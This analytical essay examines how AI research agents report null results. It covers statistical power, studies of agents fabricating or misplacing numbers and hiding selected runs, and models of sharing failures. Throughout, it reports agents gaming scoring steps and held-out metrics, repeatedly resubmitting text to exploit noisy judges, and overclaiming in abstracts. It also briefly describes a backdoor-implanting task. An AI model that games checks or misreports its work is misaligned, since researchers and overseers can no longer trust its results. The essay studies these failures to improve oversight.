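If *p* = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a null result from a test with power 0.3 (β = 0.7) lowers the probability that the effect is real only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475) = 0.42. With power 0.9, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) = 0.10.

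If a laboratory tries 100 ideas, half of which would work, and drops each one that fails a single test, then with power of 0.3 it drops about 82 ideas, including 35 that would have worked. With power of 0.9, it drops about 52, including five that would have worked.

The table shows how the answer changes with the starting probability, again with a 5% false positive rate.

| Probability before the test | After a null, power 0.3 | After a null, power 0.9 | After a positive, power 0.3 | After a positive, power 0.9 |
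|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Weak nulls do the most harm to promising ideas, because an idea that began with a 0.8 chance of working is still likely to work after failing a weak test, while a long shot was unlikely to work anyway. Low power also makes positive results less reliable, especially for long shots. Ding and colleagues stress this problem, arguing that underpowered designs and single runs make noise look like a discovery.

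More power requires more data. Suppose a baseline answers 70% of questions correctly and a new method would answer 75%. If each is tested on a separate set of about 330 questions, the power is 0.3. Raising the power to 0.9 takes about 1,670 questions per method, five times as many. Testing both methods on the same questions usually takes fewer. Power also depends on the size of the effect, so a test with a 90% chance of detecting one improvement has about a 37% chance of detecting one half as large.

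Agents can also produce a weak null on request. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told them to use defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. The first agent found that the depression score fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second found no association.

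The second agent's interval, put on the same scale, runs from −0.05 to +0.06 and includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. If the effect were as large as the first agent estimated, the second agent's analysis would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Its null is therefore weak evidence against the effect. The first result isn't reliable either, because that agent also chose its analysis to reach a requested answer.

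Fa and Culjak propose that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. This would help against false positives, but with low-powered tests it would also lead agents to reject many true claims.

### What makes a null result worth acting on

Statistical power is the first thing to check in a null result. Readers can judge it if the report gives the smallest effect that would matter and the range of effects consistent with the data.

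A null result is also weak if the agent didn't make a serious attempt to get the method working. Suppose a test has power of 0.9 when the method is implemented properly, but there is a one-in-three chance that it wasn't. A null result then lowers the probability that the idea works from 0.5 to about 0.3, instead of to about 0.1. One safeguard is a positive control, which means using the same setup to run a method already known to work. If that method fails too, the setup is probably at fault.

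A null result depends on the baseline the method was compared with, so a strong baseline matters. The TabPFN agent rebuilt a rival detector instead of using the published code, and Nguyen asked it to check its version against the original. A poor copy could have made the agent's alternative look better than it was. The baseline should also leave room for improvement, which the linear probe in the DeepMind experiment barely did.

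Results on several independent tasks help show whether a failure is general. When Nguyen and colleagues used CALD on a dataset of medical images, it caught only 19% of shifted batches with TabPFN but all of them with TabICL, a similar model. An agent that tried CALD only with TabPFN could have recorded that the method doesn't work. The DeepMind researchers had a similar reason for not changing course based only on their own sparse autoencoder result.

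The result should also be able to change a decision. Suppose that pursuing an idea takes one unit of compute and returns five when the idea works, so it is worth pursuing if its probability of working is above 0.2. For an idea that starts at 0.5, a test with power of 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.42 after a null result and 0.86 after a positive one. The laboratory should continue either way, so the test on its own can't affect the decision. With power of 0.9, a null result lowers the probability to 0.10 and the laboratory should stop.

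### Weak null results that readers can recognise

One reply is that a weak null does harm only when readers mistake it for a strong one. Someone who knows that a test had a power of 0.3 can lower their estimate from 0.5 to 0.42 and keep the research direction open. On this view, agents should report weak nulls in full instead of leaving them out.

Full reports also let readers combine small experiments. Suppose five agents independently run the same test with power of 0.3 and all get null results. If they record only "no effect", an idea that had a 0.5 probability of being true still has a probability of about 0.18. If they also publish their estimates and sample sizes, a reader can pool the data into one test with power of about 0.9. If that also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.10. The pooled data might instead reveal an effect that every agent missed. This works only if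 the experiments are similar enough to combine and no agent left out a favourable result.

Some systems already record which questions are still open. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes one for robot navigation that carries over unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations from one batch of experiments to the next. Agents that read such a record can distinguish ideas that failed from ideas that haven't been properly tested.

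The TabPFN run gives this reply some support, because an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper objected that a null result over six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is close to Nguyen's criticism. But outsiders couldn't check what the agent had tried, because Kirgis and colleagues withheld its paper and detailed logs while the human team's paper was still not public.

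The study also shows how a full description can fail to inform readers. When reviewers criticised the agents' papers, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than running better experiments. Africa found the personality paper so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. The TabPFN paper listed its limitations at length in later sections, but its introduction still claimed, as a main contribution, that no internal signal works. A person or agent who read only the introduction would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

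## Whether AI research agents leave out failed experiments

The three views rest on different guesses about how often an agent runs an experiment, gets a null result and leaves it out of its report. If agents report nearly all their failures, the main worry is whether they tested those ideas properly. If they report few, running more experiments could spread false claims faster. Several research teams have measured how often agents misreport their work, and some found very high rates, but most didn't count omitted failures.

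Suppose an agent tests a deception detector on five datasets, and the detector beats the baseline on only one. If the agent reports only that dataset, it hides four null results. If it also reports a score for a sixth dataset that it never tried, it has fabricated a result. If it reports all five results but calls the detector reliable, it overstates them. Only hiding null results directly lowers the reporting rate *r*.

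### How systems choose which result to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran a controlled test of selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that can write a machine-learning paper without human help. They invented a task so that the underlying language models wouldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as accepting a string only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

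Both systems try several candidate experiments, and an automated scoring step picks the one to take forward. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 research projects, choosing them so that the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test results. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed, so that this candidate had the worst test score. The scoring step should ignore test data, in which case it would make the same choices in both versions. Each system chose 200 times per version.

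| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems let test scores influence their choice, and about half the time The AI Scientist-v2 did so in the most extreme way possible. A paper built on the winning candidate would overstate how well the method works and could easily leave out the losing ones. Luo and colleagues measured the choice itself, which shows how failures can be left out, but they didn't count how many losing candidates the finished papers mentioned. The conflict between development and test scores was also artificial. The systems' developers gave the scoring step access to test results, and they could fix this flaw in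 the software without changing the language model.

The same team tested whether the systems would report only the more flattering of two measures. It gave them two equally valid versions of accuracy, one weighted towards strings with many shapes and the other towards strings with many colours, and corrupted some test labels to lower one of them. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly followed the order of the measures in its instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the higher one in the other three. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, though readers of the papers that gave only one measure would not see the other.

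The systems also sometimes replaced or left out data they were meant to use. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a fairly tested method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or generated its own in five of 20 runs, and it reported a perfect score in three of them. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper. These results are overstated because the systems ran an easier test and presented it as the original.

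There is more direct evidence of hidden runs from newer agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. When the evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. Because the hidden runs were nearly identical to the submitted ones, readers mainly lost evidence that the improvement was noise, rather than a record of failed ideas. The study doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

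### What the high failure rates count

The highest rate in a large sample comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, published in August 2026. Eight combinations of a language model and agent software each attempted 100 tasks once, for 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 mini. Each task came from a published scientific paper, and agents saw the existing knowledge and the open question, but not the paper's method or findings. An AI judge compared each report with the run's code, data and logs, and marked which of 45 failure patterns it showed.

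In 78.1% of runs, the judge found "overclaiming and selective narrative", defined as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed iterations. The published figures don't separate exaggeration from concealment, so an agent that reported every failure but wrote a boastful abstract could plausibly receive the same label as one that omitted half its experiments. The share of runs that hid a failure may therefore be much lower than 78.1%.

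An agent can disclose a failure and still mislead readers. In one case, an agent forecasting the energy that buildings need for heating and cooling reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its report's review section that this baseline was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. The full report discloses the problem, but someone who reads only the abstract would think the comparison was valid. In the most common pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and delivered the report without fixing it, as it did here.

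On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, about 85% of the patterns the judge marked were correct. The paper reports this accuracy only for all 45 patterns together, so the judge's accuracy on the over-claiming label is unknown. Identifying over-claiming takes more interpretation than identifying a crashed program.

Lee and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra judge check 135 agent-written follow-up papers for integrity, and 114 failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed all 540 released judgements, four for each paper, to see which criteria the papers had failed. They also cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, whose team reported fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. That figure covers invented results and experiments that didn't support their conclusions, but not failed experiments that an agent left out.

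| What the judges counted | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated findings and concealed failures (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) | 78.1% of 800 runs | Overstated and hidden results combined |
| Omitted limitations that undermine the findings (same study) | 62.2% of 800 runs | Overstated results |
| Claims with no trace in the code or logs (same study) | 60.5% of 800 runs | Fabricated results, or real work described wrongly |
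| Invented numbers, tables or charts (same study) | 3% to 36% of each system's 100 runs | Fabricated results |
| False claims of completed work (Lee and colleagues) | 68 of 135 papers | Fabricated results |
| Numbers that contradict the recorded evidence (same study) | 85 of 135 papers | Overstated or mistaken results |
| Selective reporting (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | 5% of the relevant criteria | Hidden results |

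Only the last row comes close to measuring hidden null results on their own, and its rate is by far the lowest apart from the best systems' rates of invented numbers. Part of the gap between 5% and 78.1% comes from different definitions, and part may come from different instructions. Lee and colleagues told their agents in advance how to behave, including that every number in the paper must match a log entry, while the agents in the August study received only a scientific puzzle. The units also differ, because 5% is a share of individual checks and 78.1% is a share of whole runs.

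The 5% figure is probably too low, because a judge can spot an omitted failure only if the agent saved some record of it. For 128 of the 135 papers, the agent didn't provide adequate files or records, even though the instructions required them. The requirements included a plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each random seed and a record of attempted work.

The result also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. Each judge was consistent when regrading the same paper, so the two seem to apply different standards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't determine which judge was closer to a human expert.

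### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To find out what caused the failed integrity checks, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched for each one by hand in the agents' files. Excluding settings and extraction errors left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Of the other 53, the agents had taken 47 from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and six appeared nowhere in the files. The sample contained extra numbers that an automated checker had already approved. After correcting for that, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place.

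This makes outright invention look less common than the headlines suggest, but a real number reported in the wrong place can still hide a null result. One paper reported the baseline's fidelity score, 0.9992, as the score of its proposed method. If the proposed method had done worse than the baseline, this error would have made a failed experiment look like a success. Another paper reported the result of a single random seed as the average over several seeds. If agents make such mistakes at random, about half should make the new method look worse. If most make it look better, they have the same effect as selective reporting, whatever the cause. Alfaqeeh and colleagues classified the errors by source, not by direction, so their data don't show whether most errors favor the new method.

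They see most of these errors as poor record-keeping. Typical examples are a paper that claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed 10 random seeds when the agent had run nine. Lee and colleagues found a similar mistake in a run by Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four types of mathematical kernel at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then used the same incomplete list in a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never started four other planned runs. Those four aren't hidden nulls, because they have no results, but anyone counting the gaps in a record could mistake them for failures that the agent concealed.

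Stronger models make some of these errors less often. GPT-6 Astra never failed the check that a paper's description matched its code, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 28% of the time and six of the other seven agents failed it between 56% and 84% of the time. In the August study, the best models also invented results far less often than the weakest. But all eight systems made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate, and over-claiming was among the 10 most common patterns for each. As models improve, most fabrication may therefore disappear before exaggeration declines much.

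### Rejected papers that nobody announces

Developers can also leave out failures when they report their systems' achievements. Suppose a company has its system write 20 papers, submits them all and announces only the ones that pass review. If each paper has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The announcement would be true, but readers would think the system much better than it is. The rejected papers are the null results that someone deciding whether to rely on automated research needs to know about.

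Luo and colleagues note that AI-written papers, produced with varying degrees of human involvement, have passed review at workshops of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and at that year's main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, produced one of the workshop papers. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, that one had scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and that it had withdrawn that paper after review. Because Sakana gave the total, readers can calculate that one success in three attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

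The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had tried a training penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements, and the penalty didn't bring the expected improvement. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited work on methods that disappoint in practice. The case shows that an automated system can write up a null result and that reviewers will accept one at a workshop that invites them. It is much weaker evidence of what the same system would write for a venue that rewards improvements, and most automated pipelines score their output more like that kind of venue.

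Sakana's disclosure was voluntary. A rejected workshop paper often leaves no public record, so outsiders usually can't check how many attempts came before an announced success. Counting submissions also misses drafts the developer chose not to submit. Luo and colleagues add that publicity about accepted papers encourages unscrupulous researchers to flood conferences with AI-written work under their own names. Outsiders couldn't count rejections of those papers when estimating what AI systems can do, because they wouldn't know that AI had written them.

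### Why a close reading of the logs found no concealment

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of their two agents and found no significant case of either one hiding or misrepresenting results. This seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 78.1%, especially since both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which the August study also included. In that study, Opus 4.8 had the fewest failure patterns of the eight systems but still averaged about 14 per run.

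Two papers can't rule out much, because even if agents hid results in 78% of projects, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no cases in two of them. But people who spend days with one project's logs are likely to understand it better than an AI judge that checks 45 patterns in each of 800 runs. The people reading the logs were also looking for something narrower than the August judge, which marked ordinary exaggeration as well.

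Both papers argued that something didn't work, so reporting more failed experiments would have helped their case. An agent with one good result and nine bad ones has more reason to leave out the failures. A test of concealment should therefore focus on projects where the agent claims a success.

Some agents report failures even when a success would have served them better. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed the required sample-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials the method had not been fitted to. It built its paper around these shortfalls. The researchers also read the logs of 64 runs. In 34, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement, then either documented the shortfall or went ahead with a weaker solution. The researchers criticise this behaviour because they wanted the agents to keep trying,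 but documenting a failure is better for the research record than leaving it out.

Together, these studies suggest that agents deliberately suppress failed experiments less often than they exaggerate. They give much weaker evidence about failures that agents omit without intending to deceive, for example because a scoring step discards them or nobody asks for them. These omissions leave the same gap in the record, and a large automated programme would produce them more easily than deliberate ones.

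### The missing measurement

To measure how often AI agents report their experiments, researchers would have to compare all the experiments that agents ran in real alignment projects with the ones they reported. Franco and colleagues could do this for social scientists because an archive listed all the experiments. The studies of AI agents don't make this comparison, and their tasks come mostly from physics, chemistry, biology and general machine learning. In alignment, Anthropic's system comes closest to allowing the comparison because it keeps every scored result, but its agents' papers contain no results, and people wrote the published account of the project.

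Reading more agent-written papers would do little to show whether agents leave out failed experiments. Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could tell when a system had reported only its best test result, using 100 projects with this problem and 100 without. From the paper alone, the auditor flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the others, which is little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. If half of all projects have the problem, a flag based on the paper alone raises the probability that a project is affected from 50% to 56%, and a flag based on all the material raises it to 71%.

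Developers' descriptions of their systems aren't enough to show whether agents leave out failed experiments. Ding and colleagues warn that a second coder agreed with them less often on whether developers had disclosed how they selected results than on whether the code was public. Even a clear selection rule doesn't show how many failures were left out.

To properly measure whether agents leave out failed experiments, researchers would first log every job an agent launches, using a program the agent can't control. Before looking at any results, they would decide what counts as one experiment, because a method that fails with 100 different settings could count as 100 failures or one. They would then separate null results from crashes and inconclusive runs, and check whether each null result appears in the agent's report. Ideally, they would also record where it appears, since more readers see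 a failure in the abstract than one in an appendix.

Tracing a reported number to an experiment takes more than searching for it in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a simple search accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers, because a matching value nearly always appeared somewhere. Their own checker also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it approved only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, so a person would have to check the rest.

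The researchers would also need to count successes, because the risk of accepting false claims depends on how often agents report failures compared with successes. Suppose an agent runs 40 experiments, of which 30 give null results and 10 succeed, and reports 12 of the nulls and nine of the successes. It has reported 40% of its failures and 90% of its successes, a ratio of about 44%. In the model of Nissen and colleagues, the break-even ratio is 15% for tests with 60% power and a false positive rate of 5%, but it can be 59% when false positives are five times as common as readers assume. The agent's ratio is well above the first threshold but below the second.

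About 100 independent null results would be enough to estimate the reporting rate to within 10 percentage points. Failures from the same project are likely to be reported or left out together, so the researchers would need more than 100, spread over many projects and several models. A developer that already logs every run could start by asking its agents to write a final report on each finished project and checking those reports against the logs, without telling the agents about the check.

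## How much research speed a complete record is worth

Developers have to decide how much effort to put into recording failures without knowing how many go unrecorded. The harm from an incomplete record depends on what people use it for. If they use it to choose between research directions, unrecorded failures can lead them to the wrong one, and running more experiments won't help. If agents are looking for a method that passes a reliable test, unrecorded failures mostly cause repeated work, and faster research can often make up for that.

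### Failures are cheap to write up and expensive to read

Earlier attempts to preserve failed experiments, such as journals for negative results, required researchers to do extra work for no reward. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this obstacle disappears when researchers work through AI agents, because the transcripts already contain the failures. Liu and colleagues wrote instructions that have an agent review the transcript at the end of each session and sort events into seven categories. An entry for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. They say this adds negligible overhead. *XScientist* (2026) describes a similar record that keeps crashed runs and discarded branches, so that a later agent can see whether a failed baseline was dropped without being reported. This record covers only what the original agent logged.

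The work of reading is harder to reduce. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, counts 148,150 new papers in an AI-oriented collection in the thirteen months to October 2026, or about 370 a day. Language models can process that many cheaply. The University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* puts the cost of summarising 100,000 technical papers with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $2,000, or two cents each. But it also finds that several widely used automatic measures score summaries that copy text word for word above better ones, so people still have to check summaries when the stakes are high.

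Checking agents' work takes a lot of time, as researchers at Arcadia Impact found when they studied three of their own automated alignment runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. If a researcher spent ten minutes on each of 200 submissions, reading one run would take 33 hours and cost $5,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's human recruits earned. Running five agents for 16 hours would cost about $320 in model usage, at the rate Anthropic's team reported.

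### Three runs that researchers struggled to judge

Besides reading the logs, the Arcadia team used what it calls check-ins. Partway through a run, it copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then scored how well the agent's goal matched what the researchers wanted.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making the model less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly for the held-out score. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations in the hope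 of a lucky result. Anyone counting submissions to see how often a method worked would have counted those near-duplicates as separate attempts.

In the second task, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The researchers consider this by far their best run, but they still had to verify the result, and the agents' descriptions had become very hard to follow. In one title, an agent wrote that the experiment "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

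For the third run, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that the AI safety community had absorbed its opinions from Claude. Language models judged the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, and kept resubmitting it. The researchers asked them to try new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a human draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run with a different model, and the researcher in charge dismissed the whole run. The check-ins then showed that the agents had done real work at times. In one case, a restarted agent had collected forum posts to analyse.

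The researchers therefore missed cheating in a run that looked good and useful work in one that looked bad. These are three examples from one organisation, and the check-ins depend on agents answering honestly. A reader of the case studies pointed out that asking about the competition also hints at the answer. The same reader considered the hundreds of submissions stronger evidence than anything an agent says about itself. Another reader suggested that agents submit written instructions, which a separate agent would have to follow to produce the solution. The instructions would have to be clear enough for the second agent to follow, so a person could understand them too. Anthropic's frozen method papers serve a similar purpose.

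### What happens when attention stays fixed

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a field in which writing gets cheaper but readers have no more time. For each paper, a reader can ignore it, trust it or check it. Let ρ be the probability that the paper is right, judged from its author's reputation. Using a correct result is worth *V*, using a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking costs *c*. Checking is the best choice only when

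*c*/*V* ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − *c*/*D*

If *V* is 1, *D* is 2 and *c* is 0.3, readers check papers that have between a 30% and an 85% chance of being right. They ignore papers below that range and trust papers above it. As more papers compete for the same attention, the burden of checking, *c*, rises. At *c* = 0.6 the range shrinks to 60–70%, and at *c* = 2/3 it disappears. Readers then trust every paper with more than a two-thirds chance of being right and ignore the others.

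Kuhle doesn't discuss null results, but reports of them would compete for the same attention. A null result from a low-powered test could go unchecked because the system reporting it has a good reputation, while a solid one from a new system could go unread. The model leaves out the time it takes to read a paper without checking it, so it probably understates the problem. But Kuhle shows that the trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. Improving the tools for verifying null results could therefore do more good than producing more reports.

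### Paying agents to share failures

Organisations may not share their results even when writing them up takes little effort. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes paying them to share. This is difficult because a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox. For example, if a laboratory advertises that a molecule failed as a catalyst, everyone who reads the advertisement already has the result.

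One of their proposals is a registry that charges a subscription for summaries of null results and a further fee for the details. Another is a public list of coded fingerprints, one for the settings of each experiment anyone has run. An agent planning an experiment would check the list for a match. If it found one, it would know someone had already done the experiment, but would have to pay to see the data. The list would work only if everyone described experiments in the same terms, which laboratories currently don't.

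Tomašev and colleagues recognise that paying for failures encourages people to produce them. An agent could run large numbers of pointless experiments to collect fees, or register false failures to steer rivals away from good ideas. They suggest that anyone selling a null result put down a deposit and lose it if an audit finds that the result was faked or produced only for the fee. They concede that this would favour rich institutions. Nobody has tried these designs at scale, and the audits would compete with other work for scarce attention.

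Citing Chauhan, they also say that early studies have confirmed that missing null results bias AI research systems. That overstates the evidence, because Chauhan assumed the size of the effect. Their other reason for sharing is more convincing. If most research agents run on a few similar models, the agents will tend to have the same ideas and run into the same dead ends.

The list of fingerprints could have another benefit that the paper doesn't discuss. If laboratories registered every experiment before they knew the outcome, outsiders could count the attempts even if they never saw the failures. Each entry would have to show the method tested, since a coded fingerprint alone would hide it.

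### Compressing the record

A shorter record would also save readers' time, which is the aim of the proposal by Bowkis and colleagues to condense a body of research into a few informative results. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a simpler version in a system called Station, where a "Consolidation Agent" turns the archived papers and experimental evidence into a single report of at least 8,000 words. The agent is instructed to write "one coherent scientific story" rather than a list of experiment logs.

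Failures could easily disappear at this step. Liu and colleagues argue that human papers leave out failures because they are expected to tell a tidy story, while real research branches and backtracks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest storing the full record and generating readable papers from it when someone needs them. Anything left out of a paper could then be recovered later. For someone choosing between methods, the most useful summary might be a table showing how often agents tried each method and how often it worked.

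Summaries can also repeat errors that many papers share. In Kuhle's model, each carefully written paper is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, while a share *s* of papers repeat the answer of one AI. When the AI is wrong, the correct papers make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the total. A summary that reports the majority view therefore gets the right answer only if

*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

With *q* at 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. If agents running on one model wrote every paper, the summary would still be reliable as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers adopted the model's own answer and the rest reached independent conclusions. An AI reviewer that accepted only half of the papers it disagreed with would lower the limit to about 17%. Kuhle proposes letting summaries draw on papers that no reviewer has screened. For null results, that means storing them before an automated reviewer can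 discard them.

### Choosing between research directions

A simple model shows what missing null results do to a choice between methods. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a method succeeds on a share *p* of the tasks that agents try it on. The agents report every success but only a share *r* of the null results, which they pick at random. Every experiment ends in a clear success or a clear null, and readers take the record at face value. The success rate they see is then

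*p* / [*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)]

If a method works on 20% of tasks, and agents report all of its successes but only a tenth of its null results, its recorded success rate is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 71%. If they report every result for a rival method that works on 50% of tasks, its recorded success rate is 50%. A manager comparing the two rates would pick the worse method and get 20 successes over 100 tasks instead of 50.

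The odds of success in the record are the true odds divided by *r*. The method's true odds are 0.25 and the rival's are 1, so the method looks as good as the rival when *r* is 0.25 and better when *r* is lower. If the agents also reported only a tenth of the rival's null results, the rival's recorded success rate would be 91% and the manager would choose correctly. Uneven reporting therefore misleads people comparing methods. Reporting the same small fraction of null results for both methods still makes both look far better than they are, which matters to someone deciding whether either is good enough to rely on.

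Running more experiments doesn't remove the error. If agents ran 1,000, readers would see about 280 results, and the observed success rate would usually fall within about five points of 71%. With 100,000 experiments, it would usually fall within about half a point of 71%. Ten fully reported experiments give a rough estimate, typically off by 13 points, but the estimate is correct on average. A method with a 20% success rate succeeds fewer than five times in ten about 97% of the time, so the ten experiments would also favour the right method that often.

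The table shows how many fully reported experiments are needed to estimate the true rate of 20% as accurately as an unlimited number of filtered ones, using root mean square error as the measure of accuracy.

| Null results reported | Success rate in the record | Equally accurate number of fully reported experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | About 530 |
| 50% | 33% | 9 |
| 25% | 50% | About 2 |
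| 10% | 71% | Fewer than 1 |

People can learn more from a fast programme with a reporting rate of 90% than from a slow one with a complete record, unless the slow one runs more than 500 experiments per method. If the fast programme's rate is 50%, nine careful experiments per method are enough to match it. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, a field judges whether a single claim is true, and it usually gets the answer right once reporting passes a break-even rate. Here readers want to know how often a method works, so the error shrinks gradually as reporting improves.

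A reader who knows the reporting rate can correct the record by multiplying the recorded odds by *r*. A recorded success rate of 71% means odds of 2.5, and multiplying by an *r* of 0.1 gives the true odds of 0.25. After this correction, 1,000 filtered experiments would be about as informative as 360 complete ones, and more speed would help again. But if the reader knows only that *r* is between 0.05 and 0.5, the true success rate could be anywhere from 11% to 56%. That range includes the rival method's 50%, so the reader can't tell which method is better.

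The reader doesn't need an exact figure, though, because the rival is better whenever *r* is below 0.4. An audit of 100 null results that found ten of them in the agents' reports would settle the choice, since it would put *r* between about 0.04 and 0.16, and the success rate between 9% and 29%. Knowing the total number of experiments would be better still. If agents report every success, 200 successes in 1,000 registered attempts is a 20% success rate, even if nobody publishes a failure.

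Chauhan proposes a different disclosure, a card that states what share of the claims in a system's source material are negative (8% in the sample card). That share alone wouldn't be enough to correct the record. In the example above, 29% of the reported results are null, but a method that fails 29% of the time would show the same percentage with complete reporting.

The model leaves out two things that would make the record more misleading. Agents may be more likely to hide the most damaging failures than to omit failures at random, and some reported successes will be false. It also leaves out something that would limit the harm, which is that an organisation that adopted the worse method and logged its own results would discover the mistake after about ten tasks. That is a small loss if each task takes half an hour, but in interpretability research a task can take months, and the researchers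 who tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks found out much later than they would have liked.

### Searching for one method that works

Speed is worth far more when agents are searching for something they will recognise once they find it. Suppose exactly one of 100 candidate methods works, the test is perfectly reliable, and agents don't know beforehand which candidate is best. This model is also only an illustration. If agents pick at random and keep no record of failures, each try has a one-in-100 chance of success, so they need 100 tries on average. If they share every failure and never repeat one, they need (100 + 1)/2, or about 50. An agent fleet that works twice as fast can therefore make up for not sharing, though it still uses twice the compute.

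With more candidates, the ratio gets closer to two but never exceeds it. If five of the 100 candidates worked, sharing would cut the average only from 20 tries to about 17. But the average understates how much sharing helps in unlucky searches. When only one candidate works, agents need 95 tries to be 95% sure of finding it if they share results, and 299 if they don't. A laboratory whose agents don't share would have to run about three times as fast to be equally sure of finding the method by a deadline.

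Sharing also matters more when agents think alike. Suppose five teams each test one candidate per round.

| What the teams do | Average rounds until one team succeeds |
|---|---|
| Share all failures | 10.5 |
| Keep their own notes and try candidates in different random orders | 17.2 |
| Keep no notes and pick at random | 20.4 |
| Keep their own notes but try candidates in the same order | 50.5 |

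Without sharing, teams that all start with the same favourite ideas are no faster than one team, so sharing speeds them up nearly fivefold. Real agents may behave somewhat like this. When the Arcadia researchers repeated a run independently, the agents converged on the same strategies and the same failures. Anthropic's agents also favoured similar methods, but they could see one another's failures. The risk of duplication is therefore greatest between organisations that keep their logs private.

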